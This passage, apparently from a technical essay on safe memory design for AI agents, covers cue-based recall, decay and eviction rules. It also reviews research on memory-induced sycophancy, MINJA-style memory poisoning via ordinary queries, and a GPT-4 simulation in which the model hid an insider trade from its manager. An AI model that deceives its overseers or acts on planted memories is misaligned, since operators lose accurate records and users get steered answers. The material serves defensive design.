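In another test, the researchers replaced Mem0's extraction with a prose summary of similar length that kept both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral questions dropped from 41.0% to 12.8%. This is further reason to let memories fade by deleting whole records rather than shortening them. If a mistake and its correction are separate records, the mistake is older and expires first. A rule that keeps whatever the agent recalls most often could delete the correction first.

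The users in these conversations were artificial and designed to be mistaken. Each store held memories from only one conversation, so even the products that search by cue had very little to leave out.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who asked a chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each over two weeks. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, with or without these conversations as context. The requests came from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing.

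With no context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were sycophantic. Adding a profile condensed from a student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points, while adding the conversations themselves raised it by 12. The corresponding increases were 33 and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 and 4 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. Condensed memory again had more effect than the full text, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

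They also included a control that the SE-Agent experiment lacked, using unrelated conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the user. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of the apparent effect of memory may therefore come from having more text in the context window. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another control, which gives the model a very different person's profile to test whether any profile would have the same effect.

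Results in Jain's study also differed between models. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or conversations. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with conversations, but didn't change significantly with profiles. An operator can't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor.

The highest failure rates come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 18 models on 200 cases designed to provoke sycophancy and 200 designed to provoke leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The median failure rates were 97% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

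In the main test, each model received all of the user's memories, ten on average, whatever the question. Cue-only recall ought to reduce leakage, since a search prompted by a medical question would leave out many memories about school. It should reduce sycophancy less when the stored belief is about the subject of the question.

The limits on memory might make one kind of sycophancy worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) has a category for assistants that confirm a memory they don't have. For example, a colleague might tell the office assistant, "You'll remember the director approved this in March." An agent with a complete, permanent list of its memories could check, but an agent under the three limits can't, so it needs a firm rule against taking someone's word for what it remembers.

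### Planted memories

In experiments on memory poisoning, an attacker puts misleading entries into an agent's store. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had some access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack called MINJA that needs only ordinary queries. The attacker words these queries so that the agent creates and saves the misleading records, and later searches retrieve them.

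MINJA got its records into the store very reliably. Those records later steered the agent to the attacker's answer at a high rate too, though this rate was lower on average and varied more between targets. Agents still performed normally on harmless tasks, so an operator watching only for falling performance would have missed the attack.

*MIND* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, distinguishes between an agent retrieving a planted memory and acting on it, much as *Remembering More, Risking More* does for contaminating content. If searches return a planted memory 30% of the time and the agent then follows it half the time, the attack works about 15% of the time. Memory limits can lower only the retrieval rate, but the advice to treat memories as reference material might make the agent less likely to follow the ones it retrieves.

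Cue-only recall offers little protection against MINJA, which fills the store with records that resemble future queries, so a similarity search will return them. Rolling loss would eventually remove the attacker's records, but MINJA also exploits the agent's tendency to imitate what it retrieves. Once a search returns some planted records, the agent repeats their reasoning, and the result is stored as a new record. If this continued after the attacker left, the misleading pattern could outlast every planted record. The MINJA experiments show this copying while the attacker is still sending queries, so they support the worry that memories could renew themselves but do not confirm it.

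A ban on listing doesn't hinder the attack, but it stops the agent from looking through its own store for suspicious entries, so the operator has to do that.

### The GPT-4 trading simulation

In the older GPT-4 experiment that DeChant cites as evidence on deception, Scheurer and colleagues had the model play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and then concealed this when reporting to a fictional manager, without any direct instruction in the prompt to lie.

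DeChant calls the scratchpad, which was associated with about three times as much deception, a crude form of memory. It is a poor substitute for a long-term store because it doesn't build up over weeks, nothing in it expires, and the model can read all of it without a cue. The model presumably didn't need it to remember the tip or the trade, since both were already in the same simulation. The scratchpad certainly gave the model a chance to reason before acting, and a model that reasons for longer may come up with a cover story more often, whether or not it remembers anything from earlier sessions.

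*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues instead that GPT-4 was continuing a story the prompt had set up, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. The instructions also strongly affected how often the model took the illegal trade. Whether the model had such an aim matters for theories about models' aims, but less to an operator, whose records are wrong either way if an agent conceals a trade.

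### Changed behaviour, new abilities and restricted access

The claim that memory changes behaviour is well supported by repeated experiments. Stored text changed how models responded to malware requests, customers and moral questions, even though their weights were frozen. The size of the effect is much less certain, because several experiments added new instructions along with the memories, and at least one model, GPT 5.1, hardly reacted to its memories about the user.

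Much less evidence supports the claim that memory gives agents new abilities. SE-Agent's results mainly show a loss of refusals. With memories, it succeeded at 33 of the 73 malware requests it didn't refuse, but without them it attempted only one, so we can't tell whether the memories made it better at writing malware. Bensal and colleagues did find that memories of a user who had been right led models to correct their answers to 38 to 43% of the science questions they had first got wrong. That is a real gain, although the models were more or less being given the answer.

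Saved tools are closer to what people usually mean by a new ability. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write and save a small program in the first task, then reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that searched customer data for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. When it reused the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. But the researchers didn't compare these agents with ones that had to write a new tool each time, and those agents might have made the same mistakes.

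These results also don't show an agent combining separate harmless memories, such as the unread invoices and the supplier who splits bills, into a harmful plan. The 40 handwritten cases come closest, because the agents drew a general rule from several episodes, but the researchers had planted that rule in the episodes.

Designers most need to know whether restricting access to memories prevents these problems, but almost all the evidence comes from agents with either an empty store or a full one. Emptying the store brings back the agent that the developer tested. The effects of partial restrictions are mostly unknown. None of the experiments above varied how quickly memories expire or whether the agent can list them. *PersistBench* does include a check that uses dynamic retrieval instead of a fixed set of memories, which is relevant to cue-only recall, but it covers chat assistants that don't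 use tools.

A smaller store may not be proportionally safer. One generous refund was apparently enough to change the customer-service agent's behavior, and one or two short memories were enough to change GPT-5.2's answers to many moral questions. A store cut from 10,000 memories to 5,000 could still contain a harmful one. Bensal and colleagues also varied how much of each conversation a summary kept, from very little to nearly everything, and found no consistent trend in sycophancy. At every length, the summaries did better than the extracted memories.

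## Building recall that works only by cue

A designer building cue-only recall has to decide what text to store, what counts as a cue, how to score similarity, how many memories to return and what minimum score to require. These decisions determine how often the agent misses a memory it needs and how much of the store it sees.

### What to store

Short records that each cover one event or fact usually work best. An embedding represents a text as a whole, so if the office assistant saved everything from 3 March as one long record, Tom Okafor's nut allergy would have little influence on the embedding, and a request for lunch might not retrieve the record. If it did, the program would copy the whole day into the context window.

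But a short record such as "Hospitality ceiling, £18" may lack words that later cues contain, such as "lunch". To reduce this problem, *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add keywords, tags and a description to each new memory, then computes one embedding from the original text and the additions. If the model tagged the Finance note "lunch budget", a lunch request would be much more likely to retrieve it.

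A-MEM also revises old memories. When a new one arrives, the program finds its nearest neighbours in the store, and the model may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. Because the model sees these neighbours together, a detail from a 49-day-old memory could end up in the description of a ten-day-old one and survive for another 40 days. Under rolling loss, it is safer to write each description once, from its own memory alone. But the agent would lose some performance, since scores fell when Xu and colleagues turned revision off, most of all on questions that combine several sessions.

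### Choosing the cue

A single embedding of the manager's whole request, for lunch and a meeting room, would mix the two subjects and might match neither well, so searching once for each step works better.

Whether the program or the agent writes the cue matters more for safety. If the program takes each cue from the current task, the agent sees only memories that match that task, whereas an agent that can type any query can search for "security audit" while ordering lunch. Cues from the program also help an agent that wouldn't think to search, like the one in Saha's test.

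However, the program has no access to what the agent has just worked out. If the assistant infers halfway through the task that Okafor will need a parking space, only the assistant can query the memory about parking. As a compromise, an operator could allow the agent a few typed queries per task and log them.

### Scoring similarity

A common measure is cosine similarity, which Xu and colleagues use:

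cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

Here *q* is the cue's embedding and *m* is a memory's. The program multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

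Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose "order lunch for the Okafor visit" has the embedding (6, 3, 2), which has a length of 7. The embeddings of the three memories below also have a length of 7, so the program divides each sum by 49.

| Memory | Embedding | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts | (6, 2, 3) | 36 + 6 + 6 = 48 | 0.98 |
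| Finance has capped lunches at £18 a head | (3, 6, 2) | 18 + 18 + 4 = 40 | 0.82 |
| The sales team had egg sandwiches on 2 April | (2, 6, 3) | 12 + 18 + 6 = 36 | 0.73 |

A top-3 rule returns all three memories. If the rule also requires a minimum score of 0.75, the assistant receives only the allergy and the price cap, because the egg sandwiches score just below it.

This works because Finance wrote "lunches". If the note had said "hospitality ceiling, £18", its embedding might have been (2, 3, 6), and its score would have been 33/49, or 0.67. That is lower than the egg sandwiches' score, so any minimum score low enough to admit the price cap would also admit the sandwiches.

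Search by meaning also handles exact strings badly. *Long-Term Memory (LTM) Strategies*, a guide for developers, gives error codes and version numbers as examples and recommends adding a keyword search. The office assistant would have the same trouble with purchase order numbers. To merge the two lists of results, the program can score each record by its rank in both:

score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)

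A record that comes first in both lists scores 2/61 however poor the match is. The program therefore has to apply a minimum score to each search's results before merging them.

### How many memories to return, and the minimum score

Xu and colleagues mostly return ten memories at a time. When they raised the number from 10 to 50 with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, answers generally improved, but the gains levelled off and sometimes reversed. They suggest that the extra memories add noise. For the office assistant, ten memories would take up 500 tokens and reveal a thousandth of the store.

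Top-k retrieval limits how many memories the program returns, and a minimum score allows it to return fewer or none. Without a minimum, as in the retrieval formula in *A-MEM*, some memories may have no strong connection to the cue, so recall isn't really associative. A minimum score could, for instance, keep a request for ransomware from retrieving memories of ordinary bug fixes.

No single similarity threshold suits every system. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) links two phrases as synonyms if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. In a psychology experiment, Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, accepted a participant's version of a sentence if it scored above 0.9 and checked scores between 0.8 and 0.9 by hand. Both thresholds test whether two texts mean the same thing. Recall by cue also has to link texts that differ in meaning,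 such as a lunch order and a nut allergy, so its threshold will probably have to be lower.

To set a score threshold, a developer could take a few hundred past requests, have people mark the memories needed for each one, and compare the scores of those memories with the scores of the rest. The two groups are likely to overlap, as in the Finance example, so the developer has to decide how many irrelevant memories to accept in order to retrieve one more that the agent needs. The developer would have to repeat this process with a new embedding model, because it would produce different scores.

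A second model can also read each candidate memory alongside the cue and drop the ones that don't help. According to the developers' guide, this adds about 40 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters for a task like ordering lunch.

### Following links between memories

Cosine similarity compares the cue with each memory separately, so it can miss a memory that is relevant only because of its connection to another. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease. Professor Thomas fits, but unless a single text mentions both his position at Stanford and his Alzheimer's research, it will be hard for a similarity search to pick him out from what could be thousands of Stanford professors and Alzheimer's researchers.

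Their system, HippoRAG, builds a graph in advance to help answer such questions. A language model reads each text and extracts short statements, each linking two phrases. The phrases become nodes, connected by the statements and the synonym links. When a cue arrives, the model picks out the names in it, and the program finds the closest node to each name. Activation then spreads outward from those nodes along the links.

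HippoRAG calculates the spread with personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains the result as the long-run probability that a random walk is at each node if it regularly restarts from the same place. In HippoRAG, the walk has a 50% chance at each step of restarting from the nodes that match the cue.

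Suppose that the office assistant has to confirm the visit with Okafor's office, and its store contains these memories:

- Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts.
- Dana Reed manages Tom Okafor's diary.
- Dana Reed is away until 20 April.

The graph links Okafor to nuts, Okafor to Dana Reed, and Dana Reed to 20 April. If the walk follows links in both directions, it spends 62% of its time at Okafor, 18% at Dana Reed, 16% at nuts and 4% at 20 April. HippoRAG scores each text by adding the shares of the phrases it contains. The memory of Dana Reed's absence therefore scores 0.22, while memories with no path to Okafor score zero. The assistant learns that it should write to somebody else, even though the memory mentions neither Okafor nor the visit.

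When a cue contains several names, HippoRAG favors the rarer ones by dividing each name's chance of being the walk's starting point by the number of texts it appears in. If "Finance" appears in 500 texts and "Okafor" in 20, the walk starts from Okafor 25 times as often as from Finance.

HippoRAG helped a great deal on one set of questions that needed several texts, a little on another, and not at all on a third. Those tests used GPT-3.5, so the results are dated. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) found that HippoRAG's focus on names loses context. It presents a second version of HippoRAG that also matches the cue against whole texts and uses a language model to filter the extracted statements.

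A-MEM creates its links when it saves a memory. The program finds the most similar existing memories, and a language model decides which of them have a real connection to the new one. Xu and colleagues' formulas for recall include only a similarity search, but *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes A-MEM as also following these links during recall.

Links weaken the safety case for cue-only recall, because one cue can bring up several memories for the agent to combine. A graph could easily connect the finance director who approves invoices under £500 unread with the supplier who splits large bills. A designer can reduce this risk by limiting how many links recall may follow. The extracted statements are derived copies, so they should expire with the memories they came from. The agent shouldn't be able to see the graph, since its node names amount to an index of the store.

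### Hopfield networks

A classical Hopfield network recalls memories by association and doesn't keep them as separate records. It consists of neurons, each with a value of 1 or −1, and a weighted connection between every pair. A memory is a pattern of values. To store one, the network adds 1 to the weight between each pair of neurons if their values match and subtracts 1 if they differ.

The cue is an incomplete or faulty version of the pattern. Each neuron multiplies every other neuron's value by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value. Suppose a network has stored (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and the cue is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), which is wrong in the third place. The third neuron's total is −4, so it switches to −1, which restores the stored pattern.

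All the patterns share the same connections, so they interfere with each other. *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) showed that recall works up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives the figure as 0.138, allowing for small errors in recall. At that rate, the example store's 10,000 memories would need about 72,500 neurons with 2.6 billion connections. They would probably need more, because the limit applies to random patterns and office memories often resemble one another.

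Ramsauer and colleagues' modern version can store far more. It keeps every pattern and uses this rule:

new state = *X* softmax(β *X*ᵀ state)

*X* is a table with one stored pattern in each column, and the state starts as the cue. Multiplying *X*ᵀ by the state gives each pattern's similarity to the cue. Softmax turns these similarities into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of all the patterns. A higher β gives the best match more of the weight.

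In the lunch example, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, a β of 1 gives the allergy memory a weight of 38%, the price cap 32% and the sandwiches 30%. The result is a blend that doesn't correspond to any of the three memories. With a β of 20, the allergy gets 96%.

Even a high β can't always separate similar memories. The price cap and the egg sandwiches have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the cue is the price cap itself and β is 20, the first update gives the price cap a weight of only 60% and the sandwiches 40%. Further updates bring the two weights closer to equal. Ramsauer and colleagues call such an average over similar patterns a metastable state. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) proposes changes to the update rule that make exact retrieval possible.

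The modern rule is also the calculation behind attention, which language models use to relate different parts of the text in their context window. So a model already does something like Hopfield recall on any text the program gives it.

Top-k search with a minimum score seems the better choice for the store itself. The program has to put the text of particular memories into the context window, and a blend of embeddings has no text. The classical network has no separate records, so the agent couldn't list its memories, but the operator couldn't read, date or delete individual ones either. The modern version keeps all its patterns in the table *X*, where anyone with access can go through them.

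### How far association alone can reach

Psychologists have measured how much people can recall when each memory has to serve as the cue for the next. In a free-recall experiment, people see a list of words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. Naim and colleagues propose that the average number recalled, *R*, depends only on *M*, the number of words still in memory:

*R* = √(3π*M*/2) ≈ 2.17√*M*

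According to this law, someone with 100 words in memory recalls about 22. With 10,000 items, the number would be about 217, or 2%.

The model behind the law treats recall as a walk from item to item. The walk starts at a random item and at each step moves to the most similar item, except that it can't go straight back to the one before. The similarities between items are random, but the same in both directions. Eventually the walk returns to an item it has already visited. It may then retrace its steps and branch off to new items, but in the end it enters a loop and recall stops.

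The formula follows from the chance of getting into such a loop. If every move were random, the chance of returning to any given visited item would be about 1/*M*, and any return would start a loop. The walk would then cover √(π*M*/2) items on average. Because similarity is the same in both directions, the chance of returning to a given item is only half as large, and a third of returns open a new route instead of starting a loop. The chance of a loop is therefore 1/(2*M*) × 2/3 = 1/(3*M*) for each item visited, and replacing *M* with 3*M* in √(π*M*/2) gives the formula.

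To test the law, Naim and colleagues recruited 1,039 people online and showed them lists of 8 to 512 words, or up to 128 short sentences such as "Italians eat pizza". People forget or miss some of the words on a list, so the researchers estimated *M* with a separate recognition test, in which participants had to pick the listed word from a pair. If people choose correctly 80% of the time after a list of 100 words, for example, they have about 60 words in memory and are guessing the rest. The law predicts that they will recall 17. Its predictions closely matched the results without any adjustable parameters, although people recalled slightly fewer sentences than predicted. The figure for 10,000 items is an extrapolation far beyond the longest list.

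People remember much more when they are given cues or shown the items again. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), which presents the same law, notes that people recognise far more words from a list than they recall. Tarnow (2016), in *Contiguity is limited in free recall*, puts the number of items remembered at 50 to 100 with cues or recognition, compared with six to eight in free recall.

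Every new e-mail or task is an outside cue that starts another walk elsewhere in the store, so the agent isn't confined to one loop. A top-k rule returns several memories at once, and the search branches if each one becomes a cue. The program could also skip memories it has already returned.

The law therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent with cue-only recall will see only 2% of its store. An operator who wanted something close to free recall would have to return one memory at a time and accept no typed queries, and even then each new task would start another walk. Within a single walk, though, the agent might see less than 2%, because dozens of sandwich orders in a real store may each be most similar to another sandwich order, and the walk could get stuck among them.

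### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

Recall from a model's weights also depends on cues. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually produce it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask for the venue and two for the band.

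GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason before answering. Reasoning first let models designed for it recall 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed when answering directly. A model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing a fact, so it would fail a single question less often than these figures suggest.

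Different wording made no significant difference, but rarity did. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 85% of the encoded popular ones. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. When models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others.

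A text store should have less trouble with the direction of a cue, because "Who cannot eat nuts?" and "What can't Tom Okafor eat?" should both be similar to the record of Tom's nut allergy.

The finding matters more for the argument about untested abilities, because a model may fail to produce a fact during testing and still hold it in its weights. A memory retrieved later from the store might contain the name or detail the model needs to recall that fact. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this, but the multiple-choice results show that the right text in the context window can help a model give an answer it couldn't otherwise produce. Limits on the store reduce how often this happens by chance, but they don't remove the fact from the weights.

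### When the right memory does not come up

Sometimes an agent needs a memory that has nothing obvious in common with the cue. The assistant may have recorded that the lifts will be out of order next Thursday. If the manager then asks for a fourth-floor room for Okafor, who uses a wheelchair, neither "book a room" nor "Okafor" is much like a note about lifts. A graph of linked memories helps only if it happens to connect the relevant ones.

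One remedy is to have the agent list what could go wrong with its plan before it acts, and have the program use each item as a cue. The cue "Can he get to the room?" is much closer to the note about lifts. But this gives the agent more control over what it recalls, and each extra cue exposes more of the store.

Similar memories can also crowd out the one that matters. If thirty old sandwich orders score higher than the nut allergy, a top-10 rule returns ten sandwich orders, and a minimum score doesn't help because they all pass it. The program could merge near-duplicates when it saves them, or skip any candidate too similar to one it has already chosen. But skipping can drop a useful memory. In the lunch example, the price cap and the egg sandwiches have almost identical embeddings, so if the sandwiches had ranked higher, the program would have skipped the price cap.

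The hardest failure to fix is that the agent may not detect when it needs to search its memory. Calderon and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with facts stored in a model's weights. Reasoning uses computing power, so a model ideally reasons only when direct recall isn't enough, but it then has to detect that something is missing. With an external store, the program can search at every step, whether or not the agent requests it. Most steps need no memory, so the search should usually return nothing, and it relies mainly on the minimum score to reject irrelevant memories.

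The program could also tell the agent when a memory falls just short of the minimum score, without revealing its content. Calderon and colleagues compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are confident that they know something but can't recall it, and often do recall it by thinking about related things. Such a hint might prompt the agent to try a more specific cue. But the agent could also use these hints to work out what is in the store, so the operator would have to limit them too.

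## Building rolling memory loss

Rolling memory loss needs a rule for which memories are lost and when. The rule can depend on a memory's age, how recently the agent used it, how much room is left in the store, or whether newer information contradicts it. An operator can also empty the store at intervals. These rules guarantee very different things, and several published methods of "forgetting" delete nothing.

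### Lower rank and deletion

*Generative Agents* (2023) is the best-known example of a memory that fades without disappearing. The program gives each memory a recency value based on *h*, the hours of game time since the agent last retrieved it:

recency = 0.995^*h*

The value halves every 138 hours, or just under six days, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 = 138. After 50 days without a retrieval it is 0.002.

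The memory stays in the store. The program scores each memory from 0 to 1 on recency, importance and relevance to the cue, then ranks memories by their totals, so age can lower a memory's total by at most one point out of three. If the oldest memory scores 0 for recency and 0.9 for each of the others, its total of 1.8 ranks it above a memory from this morning that scores 1 for recency and 0.3 for each of the others, for a total of 1.6. The system is old, but most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

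Mem0, a memory product, has a similar optional feature called Memory Decay. According to Mem0's *Memory eviction and forgetting in AI agents*, it multiplies a memory's search score by up to 1.5 after recent use and lowers the multiplier towards 0.3 as the memory goes unused. It doesn't delete any memories, and an old memory still comes up when it is the best match. An agent can therefore still retrieve it with a precise query.

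Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, remove faded facts from a working tier but keep them in an archive. Their program originally searched the archive only when the working tier found nothing convincing, but they dropped this restriction because it proved useless. The program now searches both tiers for every question, so a faded fact loses only the points it would have earned from the working tier.

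If the program applies a minimum score after lowering a memory's rank, the agent can lose access to that memory entirely. In the lunch example, the nut allergy had a similarity of 0.98 and the minimum was 0.75. With a multiplier of 0.3, the allergy would score 0.29. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, no cue could raise the score above 0.3, so the agent could never recall the allergy. The operator would still have the record, which might suit an auditor, but unlike with deletion, one mistake in the search code could give the agent everything back.

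### Fixed expiry dates

In the example, the assistant writes 200 memories a day and the program keeps each for an average of 50 days, so the store settles at 200 × 50 = 10,000 memories. If the assistant wrote 300 a day, the store would settle at 15,000.

A fixed expiry date guarantees a maximum age for every record, however the agent uses it, as long as the deletion happens. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* explains how to set this up on Amazon's service for running agents. The service doesn't delete long-term memories automatically, so the operator's own program runs at 2 a.m. every night and deletes records older than a set limit (90 days by default). If a step fails, the program sends an alert, but the old memories stay until somebody fixes the problem. To cover this gap, the operator could also make the search reject any record past its expiry date.

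The rule deletes memories whether or not they are still useful. Mem0 recommends it for data that must be deleted under a privacy policy or the law, but warns that it will eventually delete facts that are old but still true. The AgentCore guide therefore suggests different lifetimes for different kinds of memory: 30 to 60 days for conversation summaries, six to twelve months for facts and preferences, and possibly no limit for learned procedures. These lifetimes are meant to keep answers accurate. The guide mentions a support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved.

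Keeping procedures indefinitely seems like the wrong choice for an operator worried about untested abilities, because a saved script that worked is the kind of memory most like a new ability. Setting lifetimes by kind of memory also depends on labels, so an agent that labels its own memories chooses how long they last. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that older cognitive architectures kept the kinds of memory apart in software, whereas in today's agents a skill, a fact and an event are often the same kind of text entry with a different tag.

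### Exponential decay

Under exponential decay, a memory's retention score *R* falls by the same proportion each day:

*R* = *e*^(−λ*t*)  half-life = ln 2 / λ

Here *t* is the memory's age and λ is the decay rate. The score never reaches zero, so the program needs a threshold below which it deletes the memory. With a half-life of 15 days and a threshold of 0.1, a memory lasts about 50 days. This is equivalent to a fixed expiry date unless the program changes λ or resets *t*, and nearly every published system does one or both.

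Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, designed their rule for a chatbot companion that would forget in a natural way:

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

The strength *S* starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to it and resets *t* to zero. If *t* is in days, a memory the chatbot has never recalled has a half-life of 0.69 days, and ten recalls raise that to 7.6 days. Zhong and colleagues called the model exploratory and highly simplified.

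Edogun and colleagues measure time in conversation turns instead of days and give each kind of fact its own decay rate. Passing details fall below the threshold of 0.1 after about three turns and facts about current matters after 46, while core facts about the user never decay. Each recall restarts the count of turns and lowers the decay rate by about 14%, so a fact about current matters lasts 206 turns after its tenth recall. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) uses the MemoryBank formula, but its *S* depends on the logarithm of the number of recalls and on the memory's importance, emotional weight and number of confirmations.

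How recall lengthens a memory's life may matter more than the starting half-life. Going from 10 recalls to 40 makes a memory last at most 1.55 times as long in SuperLocalMemory, 3.7 times as long in MemoryBank and 90 times as long in Edogun's system. An operator who wants old memories to fade should prefer SuperLocalMemory's rule, in which lifetime grows with the logarithm of the number of recalls.

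Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, also vary the shape of the curve:

strength = initial strength × *e*^(−λ*t*^β)

β is 0.8 for memories in a long-term layer, so their decay slows with age, and 1.2 for those in a short-term layer, so their decay speeds up. At the base rate of λ = 0.1, a long-term memory loses half its strength in 11.25 days and a short-term one in 5.02 days. After 30 days, the long-term memory has 22% of its strength left and the short-term one 0.3%. More important memories have a lower λ. Importance depends partly on how often the agent uses a memory and how relevant it is to recent events. The program deletes a memory when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has gone unused for a set number of days.

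Some systems learn memory lifetimes instead of calculating them from a formula. *CAMeR* (2026) lists one that uses more than a thousand parameters to learn a separate lifetime for each memory, and another whose decay rule has only two parameters. An operator can calculate when a memory will fade from the two-parameter rule, but can only find out by testing when the rule is learned.

### Power-law decay

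ACT-R is a computer model of human thought, and *Always-On Agents* traces the idea of decaying activation in agent memory back to it. In ACT-R, every use of a memory leaves a trace that fades with time, and the traces add up:

strength = *t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*)

In *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025), *n* is the number of past uses, each *t* is the time since one of them, and *d* sets how fast the traces fade. In ACT-R, a memory's base activation is the logarithm of this sum.

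With *d* at 0.5, a memory used once has a strength of 1 after one day, 0.5 after four days, 0.25 after 16 and 0.125 after 64. Each halving takes four times as long as the one before, so the memory has no fixed half-life and hardly fades once it is old.

Repeated use makes memories last much longer. If the program deletes memories when their strength falls below 0.141, a memory used once lasts 50 days. Ten uses close together make the sum ten times as large and the lifetime a hundred times as long, or nearly 14 years. A power law is therefore a poor basis for rolling loss unless the operator adds a maximum age.

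ACT-R makes weak memories less likely to be retrieved but doesn't delete them. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) adds a step towards deletion by putting a memory into a "pending-forget" state when its activation falls below a threshold. Its formula also includes a minimum activation, to imitate the faint trace that human memories leave. If a designer set this minimum above the threshold, the store would keep every memory.

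### Eviction when the store is full

An operator can instead cap the store at 10,000 memories and have the program delete the oldest one whenever it writes a new one. This limits the size of the store, but how long memories last depends on how quickly the assistant writes new ones. At 200 memories a day, the cap works like a 50-day expiry date. If the office is quiet and the assistant writes only 20 a day, memories last 500 days, while at 2,000 a day they last five.

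It also lets anyone who can get the agent to save 10,000 trivial memories push out everything else, including the record of what that person did last week. The agent could also flood its own store this way. Limiting how many memories it can write in a day would help.

The program could evict the least recently used memory instead of the oldest. Mem0 recommends this for work where the subject changes quickly, such as planning trips, but warns that it can quietly remove the memory of a penicillin allergy that hasn't come up for six months. Evicting the least important memory avoids that problem if the importance scores are right, though Mem0 notes that a new scoring model can make an old threshold useless.

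A gentler version has no fixed cap and instead makes items decay faster as their number grows. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) describes such a rule for working memory. The operator could apply the same idea to a store to slow its growth.

Random eviction is another option. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes a method that imitates exponential forgetting by replacing randomly chosen material. If a store of 10,000 memories gains 200 a day and each new one replaces a random old one, the store loses 2% of its existing memories each day and half of them within 35 days. The average lifetime is still 50 days, but there is no maximum age.

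The table compares four rules at 200 writes a day. The percentages are the share of memories that remain at each age.

| Rule | After 25 days | After 60 days | After a year | Size of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at 50 days | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Replace a random memory at each write | 61% | 30% | 0.07% | 10,000 |
| Empty the store every 100 days | 75% | 40% | 0% | 0 to 20,000 |
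| Delete at random along a power law (*d* = 0.5) | 20% | 13% | 5% | 7,400 after one year, 24,000 after ten |

Power-law forgetting removes most memories quickly, but the store never settles at a fixed size because the few that survive the first weeks tend to last for years.

### Overwriting by newer information

If Finance raises the lunch cap from £18 to £20, the agent should delete the old note even if it hasn't expired. Mem0 compares each new fact with the most similar stored memories, and a language model chooses whether to add the fact, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing.

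Overwriting can remove outdated information faster than any timer, but it doesn't remove memories that nobody contradicts. If a user moves to another city and doesn't mention it, the old address stays. The model can also wrongly detect a contradiction. In Mem0's example, somebody who is in Berlin this week may still live in Lisbon. In Wei and colleagues' tests, FadeMem used GPT-4o-mini and chose the right way to handle contradictions 66% of the time. A current model would probably do better.

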